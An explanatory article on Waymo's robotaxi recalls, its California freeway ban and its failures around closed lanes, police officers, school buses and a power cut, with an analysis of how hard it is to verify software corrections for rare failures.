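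On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in all other markets the same day.

Waymo treated the closed lanes as a new defect and filed a separate recall in November. The June recall covered only its fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth. Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is unclear whether the June software should have handled these cases and failed, or never covered them.

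### An officer hidden by passing traffic

In 2024 Waymo cited a crossing guard directing traffic as a common situation that its cars could handle. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo reached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which is based on the recall filing, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

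People assume that an officer hidden by a passing lorry is still there and still wants them to wait. A program does this only if it stores the instruction and keeps applying it while the officer is out of sight. It also needs a rule for when the instruction expires. Otherwise, if the officer walks away while hidden, a car that waits for a signal directed at it could block the junction long after everyone else has left.

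Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November. By early December the last cars to be updated had been driving with the new software for only about a month, which is too short to show whether it works.

### The power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. When a situation is unclear, the cars' software requests more information from a remote worker. Waymo later explained that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer.

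Stopping to request guidance is cautious behaviour, and a single car doing so would have caused little trouble. A test with one car and one dark traffic light would probably have gone well. The problem arose because so many cars made the same request, which such a test doesn't reproduce.

### Familiar situations and conflicting rules

Most experienced drivers in the United States have waited for a school bus and driven past roadworks many times, but Waymo's failures in these situations were rare per mile. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the school bus fault fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one every 1.2 million miles. Somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 90 years to cover that distance,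 while a fleet of thousands of cars covers it in days.

The software detected the school bus, the floodwater and the officer, and each time the car began to respond correctly, so better sensors alone would have prevented few of the failures. The software then had to choose between two rules that are each sensible in other situations. For example, a car should wait for a school bus but also keep out of a bus's way, and it should stop for deep water but drive slowly through shallow water. Cruise's robotaxi failed similarly when its software chose to clear the lane after a collision. The construction zones are a partial exception because some cars failed to recognise them at all.

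Human drivers make comparable mistakes, but each has different habits and experience. Waymo's cars share one program, so a road layout that causes one car to make a mistake may well cause others to make it too. This is probably why five cars made the same mistake on one day in April and seven did on one day in May. An update can also spread a new fault through the fleet within weeks, as happened with the school buses, but it can spread a good correction just as fast.

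### Keeping cars away from a danger

Some of Waymo's remedies changed how the car behaves, for example by making it wait for school buses. Others narrowed the operating domain so that the car would avoid the situation. Keeping a car off freeways prevents it from entering a closed freeway lane but doesn't make its software better at recognising one, so the danger returns if the car goes back to freeways with the same software.

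Narrowing the domain is quick. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, while correcting their behaviour around school buses took weeks. A ban on freeway driving is also easy to check, because a map shows which roads are freeways.

The flood restrictions were less reliable because they depended on predicting where and when water would collect. Information about planned closures can also be wrong, since a construction crew can start late or put its cones somewhere else. Restrictions cannot keep cars away from situations that may occur on any street. Police officers direct traffic wherever an accident happens, so Waymo had to change the software. School buses are more predictable, and Austin's request would have kept the cars away from most of them, but Waymo would have lost several hours of service every school day.

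The freeway restriction can make rides longer and more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

### Testing a correction for a rare failure

The school bus figures show how long it takes to verify a correction on the road. The 12 citations came at about 1.7 a week. If the correction had done nothing, the chance of two weeks without a citation would have been under 4%, so a complete failure would soon have become obvious. Showing that the correction had removed at least 90% of the problem would take much longer. The expected rate would then be at most 0.17 a week, and by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 18 school weeks without a citation, or longer if one occurred in that time.

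The evidence on freeways accumulated even more slowly. Before the June update, the 13 incidents fell on three days in about 26 weeks of freeway service. Cars that enter the same construction zone on the same day are not independent tests, so it is safer to count days than cars. At that rate, even if the update did nothing, there was about a one in five chance of no incidents in the 14 weeks from 25 June to 1 October. This estimate is rough, because the fleet was growing and Waymo mentions other events that it does not describe. But even a summer without incidents would be weak evidence that the update worked.

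Engineers can test a correction without waiting for new incidents by replaying recordings of past failures with the new software and varying the position of the cones in a simulator. A correction that works on the 13 recorded incidents may still depend on something they had in common, such as the type of cone or the layout of a ramp. The simulated variations help only if they include whatever is different about the next construction zone. Waymo said in its filings that it validated the school bus correction before installing it, but not which tests it ran.

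Tests with a person behind the wheel, which Waymo is continuing on freeways, have another limitation. A careful driver takes over when the car heads for the cones, so the engineers have to work out, usually by simulation, whether the software would have corrected itself in time.

A correction can also cause new failures. The school bus fault was a side effect of an update to the prediction method. A car that slows down whenever it may be in a construction zone could brake on an open freeway because of one stray cone, and the driver behind might not expect it. If engineers make the car wait longer for a school bus, it may not move when the bus driver waves it past to let an ambulance through. Engineers therefore also have to test a correction in situations that seem unrelated to it.

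### Waymo's safety record and the regulators' objections

Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that the company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also says that, overall, it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which the IIHS study broadly supports. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

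Waymo has a reasonable case. Recalls exist to get companies to report and correct defects, so a long list may reflect careful monitoring as well as bad software. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as the company's sixth. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the December recall. But the filing does not give those figures, so outsiders cannot check Peña's claim that the cars had become better than human drivers.

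The regulators object mainly to failures that continued after a correction. The DMV imposed its ban because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and NHTSA's query concerns school bus incidents that happened after the remedy. A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still endanger road workers more than human drivers do, because very little of its mileage is near them.

Waymo also stresses that nobody was hurt in the closed freeway lanes. But with 11 incidents and no collisions, the chance of a collision in each incident could be as high as about 24%, by the formula for clean test runs. That limit assumes that the incidents were independent, and three of them happened on one day.

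Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair and now a CBS analyst, thinks self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than they do now. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), he argued that companies should introduce the cars properly before they become widespread. He was speaking in November 2025, just after a video of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta had caused alarm and California had allowed the company to operate in a much larger part of the state.

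The DMV will lift its freeway ban once Waymo demonstrates that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The announced conditions do not specify a number of miles or tests, so the department has to decide how much evidence is enough. Waymo returned to freeways in June with a correction, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn.
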